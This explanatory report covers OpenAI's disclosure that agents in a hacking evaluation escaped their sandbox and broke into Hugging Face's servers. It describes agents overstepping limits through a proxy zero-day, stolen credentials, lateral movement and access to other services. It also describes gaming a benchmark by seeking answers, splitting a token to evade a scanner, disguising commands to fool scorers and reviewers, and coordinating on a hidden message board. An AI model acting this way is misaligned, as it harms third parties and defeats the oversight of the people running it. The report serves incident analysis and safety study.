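# OpenAI's July 21, 2026 disclosure that its agents broke into Hugging Face

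## Background: the companies, the terms and Hugging Face's announcement of July 16

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their closed test environment, reached the internet and broke into the live servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face reported the break-in on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. Five days later, OpenAI announced that the intruders were its own models, which had been looking for material to help them pass the test. Over the next five weeks, the two companies and researchers from two outside organisations published fuller accounts that support much of OpenAI's announcement and correct parts of it.

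### The two companies

OpenAI, based in San Francisco, makes the ChatGPT chatbot and the GPT models behind it. Its leading models are closed, meaning customers send them requests over the internet while the models stay on machines that OpenAI controls. Hugging Face, which three French entrepreneurs founded in New York in 2016, promotes open models, which anyone can download and modify, as the German broadcaster DW explains. More than 18 million people use its site to share over 3 million models, 500,000 datasets and 1 million applications, according to the chipmaker NVIDIA, which agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face for about $12.9 billion.

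Much of the incident depended on how Hugging Face processes uploaded datasets. The site lets visitors preview and search a dataset, which requires one of Hugging Face's server processes, called a dataset worker, to open the file. Anyone with an account can therefore get a machine inside Hugging Face's network to open a file they made. Researchers also use the site to share materials for AI tests, sometimes in private collections, so it was a plausible place to look for help with a test.

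### Why OpenAI tests its models for hacking ability

A model that is good at finding flaws in software can help engineers repair them or help criminals break in. AI companies therefore try to measure this ability before releasing a model to the public. OpenAI wrote in its technical report of August 26 that it uses the results to decide which safeguards a model needs before release.

OpenAI uses two such safeguards. It trains the model to refuse hacking requests, and it adds classifiers to its products, which are separate filters that block such requests. Both interfere with measuring capability, because a model that refuses to attempt a break-in, or is blocked from attempting one, scores badly however capable it is. OpenAI (2026) wrote in its July 21 statement that it runs the test without the production classifiers to estimate "maximal cyber capabilities", and that the models involved also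 had reduced refusals.

Testing a model with its usual restraints off is a reasonable way to measure the most it can do. But it involves telling a capable model to attack something, so safety depends almost entirely on the test environment containing it. The usual argument about release only partly applies here, because the model that drove most of the intrusion was a research prototype that OpenAI says it never intended to release. OpenAI was still measuring it, in what the technical report calls routine testing.

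### The basic terms

An agent is an AI model set to work on a task by itself, running commands and using tools over many steps, whereas a chatbot stops after answering a question. The software around the model, often called a harness, runs the commands the model writes and returns the results to it, and this cycle can repeat for days. One test can run many agents at once. Three outside investigators, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the experiments that led to the break-in.

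The agents were working through ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether an agent can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed method of scoring, which lets researchers compare models. Each agent had its own sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep it from affecting other systems or reaching the internet. Agents need tools, which are hard to supply in a perfectly sealed sandbox, so OpenAI left one intended opening. The agents could install software packages through an internal server that fetched the packages for them.

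The agents got out through that server by exploiting a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker does not know about when it is first exploited and so has had zero days to fix. Installing every update promptly does not protect against a zero-day, because no update that fixes it exists yet.

A credential is a password, key or token that gives access to an account or system. Programs use tokens to identify themselves, and people regularly leave tokens in public files by mistake. An intruder who finds a working token may not need to exploit a software flaw, because the system treats whoever presents it as the account's owner. The agents found Hugging Face users' credentials exposed on the open internet.

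Visitors to a website can ordinarily ask its servers to do only what the owner allows, such as show a page or store a file. Remote code execution, which means running code on someone else's server, removes that limit. It becomes possible when a program treats part of a visitor's data as instructions and carries them out. The intruder then has the same rights as that program, and will usually look for a second weakness that gives control of the whole machine. Gaining those extra rights is called privilege escalation.

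Big sites spread their work over clusters, which are groups of machines that run as one system. Each machine in a cluster is a node. A node often holds credentials for the other systems it exchanges data with, so an intruder who controls one node can use its credentials to log in to another machine and collect more credentials there. This is called lateral movement, and it can allow an intruder who exploits a weakness in a dataset preview to reach a company's internal systems.

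### What Hugging Face reported on July 16

Hugging Face published *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its account of the attack, three days after the intruder's last recorded action. The company wrote that it had detected an intrusion into part of its production infrastructure earlier that week, and that an autonomous AI agent system had driven the attack "end to end".

According to Hugging Face, the attacker got in through a malicious dataset that exploited two weaknesses in the software that processes uploads. A loader could run code supplied from outside, and the server could be made to execute the contents of a configuration file. The attacker used these weaknesses to run code on a dataset worker. It then gained control of the underlying node, collected cloud and cluster credentials, and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend.

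Hugging Face's July 16 post called both routes code-execution paths, but the company later changed this detail. The security technologist Bruce Schneier quotes the summary of its subsequent technical timeline in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). According to that summary, only the configuration weakness let the attacker run code, while the other route let them read files on the worker, including secrets and tokens.

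Hugging Face based its first reconstruction on a log of more than 17,000 events. It used AI for most of the reading. The commercial models it tried first had blocked the work, so it ran an open-weight model (one whose files anyone can download and run) on its own servers. The analysis produced a timeline and a list of the credentials the attacker had touched, and it separated real damage from decoy activity. The company said this took hours instead of the usual days. It later counted about 17,600 actions between July 9 and July 13. Both figures are best read as minimums because they cover only the actions that Hugging Face recovered.

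Hugging Face reported unauthorised access to "a limited set of internal datasets" and to several credentials that its services used. It had not finished checking whether the attacker had reached partner or customer data. It had found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (applications that users host on the site). It had also verified that its published software packages and container images (bundles from which servers start programs) were clean.

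The important news for most users was that Hugging Face had found no tampering. Developers download models and code from the site and run them on their own machines, so an unnoticed change could have spread the intrusion to many other organisations. The finding held up in later forensic work, though the attacker came closer to tampering than the July 16 wording suggests. Hugging Face acknowledged in its timeline that the attacker had write access, but "it did not produce a change that shipped". The quotation appears in *OpenAI and Hugging Face at Black Hat 2026* (2026), a blog post by the IT company noze.

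Hugging Face had little evidence of who was responsible. It saw thousands of actions coming from a swarm of short-lived sandboxes. The attacker sent commands to the compromised machines through public web services and kept switching between these services. The agent system appeared to be built on a harness for security research, which was the closest the company came to the truth. It did not know which model was involved and offered two possibilities, both wrong: a commercial model that somebody had tricked past its refusals, or an open-weight model with no restrictions.

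Hugging Face thought it had been attacked by someone using AI as a weapon, the "agentic attacker" that the security industry had been predicting. It told law enforcement, brought in outside forensic specialists and advised users to replace their access tokens as a precaution. Its interpretation was fair given what it could see, but it could not see that the attack had started inside another company's test.

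### The public record

The accounts that followed were written by different parties, some of whom could see more of what happened than others. OpenAI described its July 21 statement as preliminary and added to it on July 28 and 29. The additions appear above the original text, so readers now see the later information first.

The technical timeline mentioned above is Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). The page is dated July 27, and Forlini (2026) gives the same date in a chronology for Fortune, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. Some sources say July 28, probably because people noticed it then. Willison (2026), a software developer with a widely read blog, linked to it that day as "just released". It is the most detailed account from the victim's side, but Hugging Face worked from its own platform logs and from records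 it recovered on an outside machine that the attacker had used as a base. The company still wrote of a single attacker, "the agent". A month later Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' own transcripts, estimated that roughly 700 agents took part in the attack.

OpenAI gave its first detailed account in a forty-minute talk on August 5 at Black Hat, a computer security conference. The speakers were Michael Dalton, who works on agent and infrastructure security at OpenAI, and Eric Wallace, an alignment researcher there. As noze pointed out, press reports of the talk disagree about when the agents took over OpenAI's internal package server, with one outlet placing it on June 26 and another between July 4 and 6. OpenAI's technical report explains the difference, since the agents compromised the server on June 26 and their activity brought it down late on July 4.

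That technical report is the fullest source on what happened inside OpenAI. It is also OpenAI's account of its own failure, although the company hired outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings. The METR–Redwood report, published the same day, is the closest thing to an independent check. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research, spent six days in total at OpenAI's offices. They took no payment for the assessment and received over a thousand unredacted transcripts.

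They acknowledged limits to their independence. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their text, though they wrote that no redaction affected anything important to their conclusions except where noted. They looked mostly at July 7 to 13 and left OpenAI's own investigation out of scope. They did not see the technical report before publication, but OpenAI drew on their work in writing it. So where the two reports agree about the agents' behaviour, they are not always independent evidence.

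| Date (2026) | Publication | What it contributed |
|---|---|---|
| July 16 | Hugging Face, first disclosure | The break-in from the victim's side, with the responsible party unknown |
| July 21 | OpenAI, July 21 statement | Admission that its own models were responsible |
| July 27 | Hugging Face, technical timeline | Forensic reconstruction of the intrusion from July 9 to 13 |
| July 28–29 | OpenAI, additions to the July 21 statement | The name of the exploited package software, accounts accessed on other services, and the outside reviewers |
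| August 5 | OpenAI, talk at Black Hat | First detailed account of events inside OpenAI, going back to May |
| August 26 | OpenAI, technical report | Full written account, with planned changes |
| August 26 | Wijk and colleagues, METR–Redwood report | Outside analysis of the agents' behaviour and reasoning |

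## What OpenAI announced on July 21

OpenAI published its statement on Tuesday, July 21, 2026, as a blog post of about a thousand words. The company makes the admission in a short introduction, then describes the incident, lists five actions and comments on testing models for hacking ability. The post ends with a quotation from Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive.

OpenAI seems not to have changed the substance of this text when it later added to the page. *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026), published in Fortune that afternoon, quotes several sentences that match the present wording. *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (Axios, 2026), from the same day, quotes the text with a one-word difference, "We consider this to be" where the page now has "We consider this incident to be". Either Axios miscopied the phrase or OpenAI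 edited it later, but the meaning is the same. *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026), published a day later, reproduces the title and some longer passages exactly as they now appear.

*OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) puts "tightly controlled digital testing ground" in quotation marks, as if OpenAI had described its test environment that way, but the phrase is not in OpenAI's statement. The article draws on three news agencies, so one of them probably coined the phrase to explain what a sandbox is.

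### The account of the incident

OpenAI began with the break-in that Hugging Face had reported on July 16. It called the break-in "a new kind of security incident" and said it expected more as models became better at hacking. In the second sentence, it admitted that "a combination of OpenAI models" had driven the incident. These included GPT-5.6 Sol, released publicly that month, and an unnamed "even more capable pre-release model." All the models had reduced refusals for cybersecurity requests.

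OpenAI introduced the two models with the word "including", which left open the possibility of others. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, also left it open in an interview with Fortune. Forlini reported his saying that OpenAI had "mentioned two of them" and had otherwise spoken only of a combination. According to the technical report, there were two models.

OpenAI described the test as an internal evaluation that prompts models to attempt advanced exploitation "using complex attack paths". It mentioned the test's name, ExploitGym, in passing a paragraph later. OpenAI wrote that it runs such tests in a "highly isolated environment", except that the models could install software through a third-party package proxy. The proxy was the only way out of the environment, and OpenAI believed it controlled it.

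According to the statement, the models spent "a substantial amount of inference compute", meaning computing power used to run a model rather than train it, looking for a way onto the open internet. They found and exploited a zero-day in the package proxy, then gained extra rights and moved from machine to machine inside OpenAI's research environment until they reached one with internet access. The proxy flaw was in the vendor's software, but the later steps took place on OpenAI's own machines, and OpenAI did not explain what had allowed the models to move between them so freely.

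Once online, the models inferred that Hugging Face "potentially hosted" models, datasets and solutions for ExploitGym. OpenAI did not say what this inference was based on or confirm that it was right. Kahn and Forlini went further than OpenAI, writing that the models had "correctly surmised" where the solutions were.

OpenAI was also vague about what the models obtained. It wrote that they had combined several weaknesses "to obtain test solutions directly from Hugging Face's production database". That wording gives the purpose of the attack but only implies that it succeeded. Later in the disclosure, OpenAI wrote that the model had found ways to reach "secret information that it could use to cheat the evaluation". It did not specify which files the models took, whether the files contained the right answers, or whether any agent used them to pass the test.

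OpenAI gave what it called "one example" of how the model got in. It said the model had used stolen credentials and zero-day vulnerabilities to find a way to run code on Hugging Face's servers. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* describes this as "materially different" from Hugging Face's version, in which the attacker got in through a malicious dataset. The two versions can be reconciled, because uploading a dataset requires an account, which a stolen credential provides, and the dataset can then exploit a flaw in the software that opens it. OpenAI's technical report later described both steps.

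OpenAI's statement doesn't make clear how many models attacked Hugging Face, partly because it switches from plural to singular halfway through a paragraph. OpenAI wrote that "the models" inferred where the solutions might be, and then that "the model" went looking for them. Journalists gave different numbers. Kahn and Forlini reported that "two of its AI models" had carried out the attack, while the Axios and DW headlines mentioned only one.

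The announcement is easiest to misread on who noticed the attack. Right after describing the break-in, OpenAI wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". In the next paragraph, it credited Hugging Face's team with detecting and stopping the activity on Hugging Face's side, and with starting the clean-up before the two companies spoke. Both statements can be true, but OpenAI gave no dates, and the order of the sentences suggests that it spotted the attack on Hugging Face by itself. Kahn and Forlini read it that way, reporting that OpenAI had detected the attack and then contacted Hugging Face to disclose it. According to the technical report, the alert that started the investigation concerned activity on OpenAI's own systems and came three days after Hugging Face had made the attack public.

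To explain the models' behavior, OpenAI wrote that "all evidence" suggested they were "hyperfocused" on solving ExploitGym and had gone to "extreme lengths" for "a rather narrow testing goal". This is partly reassuring, since it implies that nobody had told the models to attack Hugging Face and that they had no larger aim. But the explanation is thin, because "hyperfocused" describes how hard the models tried, not why they treated another company's servers as a legitimate place to look for answers. "All evidence" was also a strong phrase for an investigation that had connected the two incidents only the day before.

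### The five promised actions

OpenAI listed five things that it was doing:

1. It was putting strict controls on the configuration of its infrastructure, at the cost of slower research, until the flaws had been fixed. It was also briefing its Safety and Security Committee, a board-level body, on the effects.
2. It was working with Hugging Face on the forensic investigation.
3. It had reported the zero-day to the vendor of the proxy software and was working with the vendor on a patch.
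4. It had brought Hugging Face into its trusted access programme, through which approved security teams get versions of its models with fewer restrictions on hacking work.
5. It was adding stronger protections around future training and testing.

Most of this was already under way, and OpenAI promised the rest. None of it had a deadline. The infrastructure controls matter most for preventing another escape, but OpenAI did not describe them.

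OpenAI linked the item on future training and testing to its post from the day before, *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), about a model it had trained to work by itself for very long periods. In one test, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack, the workplace messaging service, but the task's own instructions called for posting them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model followed the task's instructions, spent an hour finding a flaw in its sandbox, and posted to GitHub. In another case, a scanner blocked the model because it had detected a login token. The model then split the token in two and rejoined the pieces while its program was running, so that the scanner could not detect the whole token.

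OpenAI had responded by pausing internal use of the model, then restored limited access after building a new monitor. The monitor follows a whole session, not just single actions, and can pause it if the model seems to be getting around a limit. In the July 21 statement, OpenAI wrote that "these deployment safeguards were intentionally not enabled" during the ExploitGym test, because the test was meant to measure hacking ability. Readers therefore learned within two days that the monitor existed and that it was off when the models escaped their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face.

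Kahn and Forlini reported that the long-running model was the unreleased model involved in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI did not say so in either post.

### How OpenAI framed it

The announcement's title, "OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation", omits the fact that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face's servers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also left this out of his post on X that day, which was three short sentences and a link. He wrote that "we had a significant security incident during evaluation of our models", said OpenAI was sharing what it had learned so far, and thanked Hugging Face "for the partnership on this". People who did not follow the link could easily have concluded that OpenAI was the victim and Hugging Face had come to help.

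*Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026) quotes Timnit Gebru, who runs the Distributed AI Research Institute, complaining that OpenAI billed as a partnership a case in which Hugging Face had caught an intruder that turned out to be OpenAI. She has a point about the announcement's title. "Partner" is accurate for the investigation, which the two companies were conducting together, but it is odd for the title to focus on the investigation when the announcement admits that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

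OpenAI also called its findings preliminary, and that part of its framing was fair. According to the technical report, OpenAI found evidence on July 20 that its agents might be behind the Hugging Face break-in, and it published on July 21. A company that discloses an incident a day after finding such evidence will get some things wrong and leave others out. If OpenAI had waited for a complete account, Hugging Face's users would have gone another five weeks without knowing who had broken in.

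Most news reports picked up OpenAI's phrase "unprecedented cyber incident". OpenAI did not specify what was unprecedented about it. The new element was that the models broke into another company after escaping their sandbox. Models had escaped from sandboxes before. OpenAI had described its own GitHub case a day earlier, and Kahn and Forlini recalled that Anthropic's Mythos model had once got out of a sandbox and emailed a researcher. In the same sentence, OpenAI said the incident involved "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities", the kind of language companies usually use to sell products.

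Other critics focused on whose actions OpenAI describes. In its account of the break-in, the models identify, exploit, infer and search, while OpenAI's staff hardly appear until they discover the activity. The media researcher Johannes Klingebiel complained in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that the companies were blaming the model when OpenAI should have admitted that it had botched an experiment. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, argued in WNYC's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* that this framing deflects some criticism from the company. They are right about the emphasis, but OpenAI did disclose the human decisions involved. It wrote that it had reduced the models' refusals, run the test without classifiers and deliberately left the deployment safeguards off. It gave reasons for these decisions but did not call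 any of them a mistake.

In the last part of the statement, OpenAI cited tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, which found that models such as GPT-5.6 Sol are increasingly able to carry out long, multi-step hacking operations. OpenAI wrote that the incident implied these "theoretical capabilities" also applied in the real world. It concluded that safeguards have to keep pace with capabilities, and that security teams need strong models to find weaknesses before attackers do. It then invited other defenders to apply for trusted access.

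The argument about defenders has real support, but OpenAI left out the strongest evidence for it. Hugging Face had complained on July 16 that commercial models blocked its analysis of the attack. OpenAI's July 21 statement mentioned that Hugging Face had used open-source models but didn't explain why. OpenAI in effect answered the complaint by giving Hugging Face trusted access. However, the argument has little to do with the failure that caused the incident, because a better defensive model at Hugging Face would not have kept OpenAI's agents inside OpenAI's sandbox.

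The post about the break-in ends with a quotation from Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, which Kahn and Forlini say he provided for the post. He first thanks OpenAI for its collaboration, then calls the incident "possibly the first of its kind" and argues that AI safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret". Hugging Face promotes open models, so this reads as a polite dig at companies with closed models, such as OpenAI. Heather Ceylan, who is in charge of information security at the software company Box, found the result "a little too clean". Straight Arrow quotes her view that OpenAI got to show off a frightening capability while presenting itself as responsible, and Hugging Face got to promote openness.

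### What OpenAI added to the page

OpenAI soon came under pressure to explain more. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a spokesperson promised a technical report on July 24 without giving a date for it. The company posted a similar message on X, which ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* dates to July 25. On August 5, an undated note at the top of the July 21 page used much the same words, promising the report "in the coming weeks". OpenAI has since replaced the note with a line, dated August 26, that links to its findings.

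The dated additions are more substantial. On July 28 OpenAI published seven points, on these subjects:

- **The unreleased model.** OpenAI now described it as "an internal-only research prototype" that it had never meant to release, and which it had since deactivated and encrypted.
- **The way out.** The proxy software was Artifactory, and reviewing it had turned up further flaws, which OpenAI had also reported to the vendor.
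- **Cooperation.** OpenAI had contributed to Hugging Face's own account of the attack.
- **Scale.** OpenAI had so far found no other activity by its models as serious as the Hugging Face intrusion.
- **Other accounts.** As part of the incident, the models had used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on four other services.
- **Public web tools.** The models had also used sites for sharing text or taking screenshots, without breaking into them.
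- **Internal review.** OpenAI's safety committees would examine the results.

In an addition to its original text, OpenAI wrote that no models "planned for upcoming release" had been involved in exploiting Hugging Face. Forlini summarised this as meaning that none of the models involved were intended for release, which cannot be right, because GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, was already on the market. OpenAI's sentence is true of GPT-5.6 Sol only because of the word "upcoming". The addition also changed the meaning of "pre-release", which OpenAI left in the original text and which any reader would have taken to mean a model that was on its way to the public.

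The most serious news was that the models had accessed four other accounts. They used one to relay traffic and stage their work, and another to store data. They only read from the remaining two, which played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI added in brackets that its models had also accessed "a few accounts" during other evaluations, so the problem was not confined to the Hugging Face incident.

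On July 29 OpenAI added two points about its outside reviewers, naming CrowdStrike, METR and Redwood Research.

### What the original text left out

Three days after the statement, Forlini noted that neither company had given the exact date of the attack. OpenAI had also not explained how its models worked together or which of its controls failed. The Record had already pointed out that OpenAI did not say what data the agent accessed or how long it had access. Ryan Greenblatt, who later co-wrote the METR–Redwood report, posted thirteen points he wanted clarified, including whether the two models had colluded.

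Most of the answers came out over the following five weeks.

| Missing on July 21 | What later came out | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Dates of the attack | July 9 to 13 | Hugging Face's timeline, July 27 |
| Name of the proxy software | Artifactory, made by JFrog | July 28 addition |
| Other services entered | Four accounts on four services | July 28 addition |
| Number of agents | Roughly 700 in the attack | METR–Redwood report, August 26 |
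| When OpenAI noticed | An alert on July 19, and a link to Hugging Face on July 20 | OpenAI, technical report, August 26 |
| Earlier warning signs | Agents misusing Artifactory from May onwards | OpenAI, technical report, August 26 |

OpenAI had a good reason not to name the software, since the vendor was still working on a patch on July 21 and the name would have told attackers where to look. OpenAI may not yet have known the number of agents or the other services, since both took investigation to establish.

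OpenAI's failure to say when it noticed is harder to excuse. The alert was two days old, and one more sentence giving its date would have shown readers at once that Hugging Face had found the intruder first.

The most important omission from the July 21 statement is the earlier warning signs. Its account begins with the models looking for a way out of the sandbox during one evaluation. According to the technical report, an internal team saw agents using Artifactory as a message board and reaching the internet without permission in late May. On June 27, responders traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On July 5, responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of Artifactory, and they took it offline. Hacking tests resumed on July 7.

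It is unclear how much of this the people who wrote the statement knew. According to the technical report, in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the message board. But people at OpenAI did know about the Artifactory compromise. The company had reported the flaw behind it to JFrog on July 6, two days before agents used a different flaw in the same software to reach the internet again.

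## The models involved and the safeguards that were off

On July 21, OpenAI blamed two models but named only one, GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship of a family it had released that month. It described the other, which had done most of the damage, as "an even more capable pre-release model", then changed that description twice in five weeks.

### The unreleased model

On July 28, OpenAI called the model an internal prototype that it had never meant to release. In its August 26 technical report, OpenAI added that the model was "comparable in scale" to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained the model for persistence and for working with other agents, among other abilities, and only a few staff had used it.

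OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a shorter account from the same day, calls the model "Internal Model 1", and the METR–Redwood report calls it HPIM, for "highly-persistent internal model". According to the shorter account, OpenAI began training it in May or June, so it had been in training for at most about two months when it attacked Hugging Face.

"Even more capable" and "comparable in scale" can both be true. Scale usually means a model's size or the computing power used to train it, and two models of the same scale can differ a lot in ability if their later training differs. Persistence alone would help on a test that lets agents work for days. But OpenAI has published no test scores for the research model, so outsiders can't check how much more capable it was, or at which tasks. Wijk and colleagues could not run it because OpenAI had already shut it down,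 and OpenAI redacted part of what they wrote about its training and use.

"Pre-release" is harder to reconcile with "never intended for release". The most likely explanation is that OpenAI used the word loosely on July 21 to mean "unreleased". The correction also doesn't make clear how separate the prototype was from OpenAI's products. A research model can contribute to a product indirectly, for example by generating training data for it, and Wijk and colleagues say they did not investigate this. After the incident, OpenAI stopped running both the prototype and the models derived from it.

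A third model broke into OpenAI's own systems on July 19, after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. Its agents found material that earlier agents had left in Artifactory and used it to regain administrator access. OpenAI describes this model as a relative of Astra, its next planned release, with different post-training (the later stage of training, which shapes much of a model's behaviour). OpenAI has separately written that Astra "was not involved in exploiting Hugging Face". As far as anyone has established, only two models took part in that attack.

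### What each model did

The two models played very unequal parts in the attack. The table lists the actions OpenAI attributes to each model in its technical report and the METR–Redwood estimate of each model's share.

| | Internal research model | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the attacking agents | About 95% | About 5% |
| Exposed credentials | Found 14 belonging to Hugging Face users and shared them | Confirmed that some worked and created a repository on the site |
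| Hugging Face's dataset workers | Found the first way to read secrets from them, and built a tool for controlling many at once | Repeated a known exploit to run code on one |
| Deeper access | Full control of a production machine, then access to clusters, cloud accounts, private code and the company's messaging platform | Temporary credentials for one machine, with requests for wider access denied |
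| Private data | Datasets, archives and code | A small number of rows from datasets |

GPT-5.6 Sol agents also posted on the message board, an improvised channel that agents in separate sandboxes used to exchange notes. One Sol agent took a Hugging Face credential from the board and used it to read ten protected rows of a dataset for evaluating models. Another copied private rows into a public dataset.

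The research model's 95% share of the attackers depends partly on how many agents of each kind OpenAI launched, which Wijk and colleagues do not report, so it does not by itself show that the research model was more inclined to attack. Of their 1,196 transcripts that mention the main message board, 122 (about 10%) came from GPT-5.6 Sol, but that model accounted for only about 5% of the attackers. This rough comparison suggests that a GPT-5.6 Sol agent that reached the board joined the attack about half as often as an agent running the research model. Differences in when the agents started and how long they could run may explain some of that gap.

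GPT-5.6 Sol's part was small but matters because it was the model outsiders could use. With its usual restraints reduced, it ran code on another company's production server. Another agent had already demonstrated the exploit, so this doesn't establish that GPT-5.6 Sol would have found the weakness by itself.

### How many agents took part

The July 21 Axios headline, "OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models", is nearly right about the models, given the research model's share, but it misleadingly suggests a single intruder. A company can run thousands of copies of one model at once, and each copy is a separate agent with its own task, sandbox and record of what it has done so far.

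Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 1,200 agents used the message board between July 8 and 13, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so only a small minority used the board. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% took part, some perhaps only briefly.

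The investigators concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, and this figure is fairly solid. OpenAI selected the transcripts by searching for those that mentioned the board's location. The investigators then picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each one to its author.

The figure for the attack is less certain because someone has to judge what counts as taking part. The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the investigators gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models they were investigating. They warn that it made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading.

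The analysis identified eleven agents as the main coordinators of the attack, with no single agent in charge. All eleven had stopped running by early on July 12. Hugging Face tends to write about "the agent", which is understandable because the attackers shared stolen credentials and outside staging machines, so their work would have looked like one operation to the company.

### Which safeguards were off

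OpenAI trains its public models to refuse certain requests and adds other safeguards on top. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document it published with the model, classifiers monitor GPT-5.6 Sol while it writes and can interrupt an answer, and other systems scan conversations for unsafe material. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the model also receives standing instructions before any task, called a system prompt, that tell it to stay within bounds. An optional Codex feature called auto-review has a second model check commands that need special permissions before they run.

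OpenAI ran the ExploitGym agents without the classifiers, the production system prompts or auto-review. It also reduced the models' trained refusals but apparently did not remove them. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, neither model was a "helpful-only" version, trained to comply with any request. OpenAI's published accounts don't explain how it reduced the refusals.

Refusals are unreliable even at full strength. In tests that OpenAI described later, GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 59% of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help. But those tests involve someone deliberately trying to fool the model, which is a different problem from an agent that ends up attacking a system while working on a task.

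Removing these layers is normal in a capability test because they would hide some of the model's ability. Outside testers do the same. *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by Irregular, a security lab that works with AI developers, covers tests without the hacking safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products. Irregular cautions against reading the results as a measure of the model with those safeguards on. The practice also carries risks outside OpenAI. OpenAI has reported that its models reached the public internet during tests at two outside organisations, in incidents separate from the Hugging Face attack.

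The need to measure ability is a much weaker reason for leaving off monitoring, because a monitor that alerts a person to what an agent is doing doesn't change the score the way a classifier that blocks an attack does. OpenAI already used monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, on many training runs and on most of its internal coding agents, but not on the ExploitGym runs. In its August summary, OpenAI listed the failure to extend its safeguards to all internal evaluations as one factor in the incident. It now requires chain-of-thought monitoring in evaluations where models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools, so it evidently thinks such tests can run with a monitor on.

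### OpenAI's tests of the missing safeguards

After the incident, OpenAI tried to find out what its safeguards would have done. For one experiment, it built an evaluation that measures how often a model attacks infrastructure outside its assignment while working on ExploitGym. Replacing the simple, generic prompts used for research models with the production harness and system prompt could cut that rate more than 100-fold. OpenAI called the result preliminary, and it identifies the harness as ChatGPT's in one passage and Codex's in another.

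If a drop that large holds up, much of the behaviour depends on the instructions and software around the model, which are far easier to change than its training. But OpenAI gives only the ratio, without the underlying rates, the number of runs or the model it tested. It had stopped running the research model by July 25, so the experiment may not have included the model responsible for most of the attack. OpenAI also says only that the rate "can drop" by this much, which could describe the best result rather than the typical one.

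Even a real 100-fold drop might not be enough with this many agents. If the number of attackers had fallen by the same factor, about 7 agents would have taken part instead of 700. According to Wijk and colleagues, a single agent found the exposed Hugging Face credentials on July 10 and, the next morning, the first way to extract secrets from the company's servers. But a handful of agents would have had far fewer discoveries to share, so the attack might have stalled early.

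In a second experiment, OpenAI applied auto-review to recorded runs from the incident and found that the reviewing model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. OpenAI called this result preliminary too. It doesn't say how many runs it tested or how often auto-review flagged harmless actions, and too many false alarms would make auto-review impractical.

A replay of old recordings also can't show what the agents would have done after being blocked. An early block might have ended the attack, since the later steps depended on the earlier ones. Or the agents might have looked for a way around the reviewer, as they did with other obstacles. Some had already developed a way to show one command in their transcript while running another. They meant it to fool the test's scorer, but it could also mislead a reviewer that checks only the written command.

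OpenAI also reported that its production classifiers would have flagged the high-risk answers in ExploitGym as unsafe. This is limited evidence, because ExploitGym asks models to write working attacks, so an effective classifier should also flag an agent that is following the rules. The finding does suggest that a customer could not easily have run this test through OpenAI's products. Wijk and colleagues thought the classifiers would probably have blocked many of the actions in the attack, but they did not examine the question.

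OpenAI says its current chain-of-thought monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But OpenAI acknowledges that it used what it learned from the incident to improve the system's detection of the kinds of behaviour involved, and a detector tuned on an attack will usually catch that attack. It is unclear how well the system would detect an unfamiliar attack, or whether the staff who received the alert would have stopped the run. OpenAI's responders had let a run continue on June 27.

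Together, the experiments are decent evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol was much less likely to behave this way in OpenAI's products. They are weaker evidence that the same safeguards would have contained hundreds of cooperating agents in OpenAI's research environment, because OpenAI has not reported testing that.

### GPT-5.6 Sol's record in earlier hacking tests

OpenAI published the GPT-5.6 system card on July 9, the day the intrusion began, according to Hugging Face. The card rated GPT-5.6 Sol "High" for hacking ability, one level below "Critical". OpenAI considers a model Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a broad goal.

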